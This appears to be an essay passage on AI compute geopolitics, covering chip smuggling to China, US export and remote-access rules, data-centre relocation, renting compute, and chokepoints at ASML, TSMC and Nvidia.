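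Smuggling replaces some of the restricted chips. Chinese companies have used smuggled chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to build several large clusters in China, though industry insiders told Hindustan Times that these fall far short of demand. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that banned Blackwell Ultra chips were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese firms, diverted advanced chips to China. A cluster big enough to train a frontier model is harder to hide than a crate of chips.

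Beijing also blocks chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in its new data centres and told state-funded centres to buy domestic chips, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. China gave up some compute in the short term to build a market for its own chip makers. Partly for that reason, its developers trained in Southeast Asia, and they are now short of Nvidia chips both there and in China.

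### What a leader can lose

A costly rule in one country can push new data centres into another. In the Carnegie model, a 5% change in revenue changes a centre's value by 8.5%. If losses work like gains, a rule that took 3.2% of an American centre's revenue would lower its value as much as a one-year delay would, enough to drop the United States from second place to fifth. Safety monitoring could plausibly cost that much. At OpenAI's overhead of about 20%, monitoring around a sixth of a centre's workload would be enough to reach 3.2%.

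Moving its chips wouldn't exempt OpenAI from a rule that applied to the company itself. A developer can avoid a moratorium on data centres in Virginia by building in Texas or Finland. But a law that required every American frontier developer to monitor its models, or to wait 60 days before using a new one for research, could apply wherever the chips were. The export rules already work this way for Chinese companies. To avoid such a law, a developer would have to move its headquarters, and probably many of its staff and contracts, which is much harder than choosing a different site.

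Relocation is also slower than one might expect from the growth figures. An American data centre takes about two years from approval to opening, so companies have already chosen most of the sites that will open by the end of 2028. At Epoch's rate, the world's compute would grow more than sixfold by then. A costly rule passed tomorrow would have little effect on where those data centres are built. It could affect which of them get the chips, since sellers can redirect a shipment in weeks, but only if a site elsewhere had spare power and space.

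Developers that are behind can rent compute instead of waiting for new data centres. If an American slowdown left capacity unused, a Chinese developer could rent it and gain in weeks what would take years to build. This was a serious risk until November. The remote-access rule has reduced it, at least while the rule stands, but a rival in France or Japan could still rent the same chips without a licence.

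### What a leader can gain

A leading AI company can also rent compute, even from a rival. Anthropic will pay $3.1 billion a month for compute from SpaceXAI, which develops the competing Grok models. At the prices in the Carnegie model, that equals the revenue of about fifteen 100-megawatt data centres, each of which would take two years to build. The real contract probably uses other prices and chips, but renting clearly saves time. By contrast, an oil company that runs short can't take over a competitor's field for a few months and then return it.

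A developer that moves compute into safety work can rent more to make up for it. If it devotes 20% of its compute to safety, it needs 25% more in total to restore its research to the old level. Increasing Anthropic's compute commitments for the next 12 months by 25% would cost about $17 billion, or more at short-term prices. The limit would be the amount of spare capacity available. Any compute Anthropic rented would also be unavailable to its rivals, including the one renting it out.

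The same chips can run a safety test today and train a more capable model tomorrow. A leader can therefore move compute from safety back to training if it sees a rival catching up, which makes setting that compute aside less risky. But this also gives rivals less reason to trust its restraint. The leader could easily break a promise to use a cluster only for safety, even overnight, and no one outside would notice unless an evaluator could see what the chips were doing.

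#### The fixed points in the supply chain

The American government can also deny compute to others, because the means of making chips, unlike the chips themselves, can't be moved. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips, and Nvidia designs them. China has put more than $150 billion into its own industry since 2014, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, yet its output of AI chips in 2025 was only 1% to 4% of the American total. Anthropic, an interested party, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's planned output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

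Most of these fixed points lie outside the United States, so Washington needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to use them. Each use also has drawbacks. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay, argues that the export controls have cost chip and equipment companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals, and blocked cooperation on AI safety. China has fixed points of its own in minerals processing, and it supplies some parts for American electrical transformers.

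The essay's other main claim is that controls push China to replace American technology. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily years before the controls began and that the compute gap appears to be widening. The output figures support Anthropic's position so far, but they measure only quantity, and a few successful training runs on Chinese chips would matter more than total output. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times. If V5 comes close to the frontier, denying China access to Nvidia's chips will achieve less. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

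### Owner, location and control

An oil field's location is usually clear, and the government there usually controls it. Compute can be owned in one country, housed in another and used in a third, so a country's share depends on whether one counts by owner, location or user. By location, China had 14% of the world's advanced AI compute in 2025. If a country with 14% rented 24% of the compute it used from abroad, it would be using about 18% of the world total. By ownership, Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world total, including its machines in every country.

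A government has some power over the data centres it hosts. It can tax the operator, inspect the site and require companies to keep certain data in the country, and in a crisis it could cut off the electricity. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a Microsoft centre in Kenya would still be largely foreign-run. Kenya would not control the models trained there, and any model it kept running without the developer's updates would soon be out of date.

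A country can have some control over compute that it neither owns nor hosts. A Singaporean company can own chips in the Malaysian state of Johor and rent them to ByteDance, and the United States can still require a licence because the chips depend on American technology. Malaysia can close the site, but it can't overrule that requirement without risking its supply of new chips. This control gets stronger as compute grows faster, since a data centre cut off from new chips soon falls behind.

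Restricting Chinese companies' access to rented compute depends on knowing who the customer is. The US Bureau of Industry and Security expects suppliers to ask foreign data centres whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese AI companies are already exploring ways to rent compute in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. Insiders consider such deals risky and doubt that they can secure clusters large enough to train new models. Smaller clusters would still be useful for experiments or for serving customers, which would free chips in China for training.
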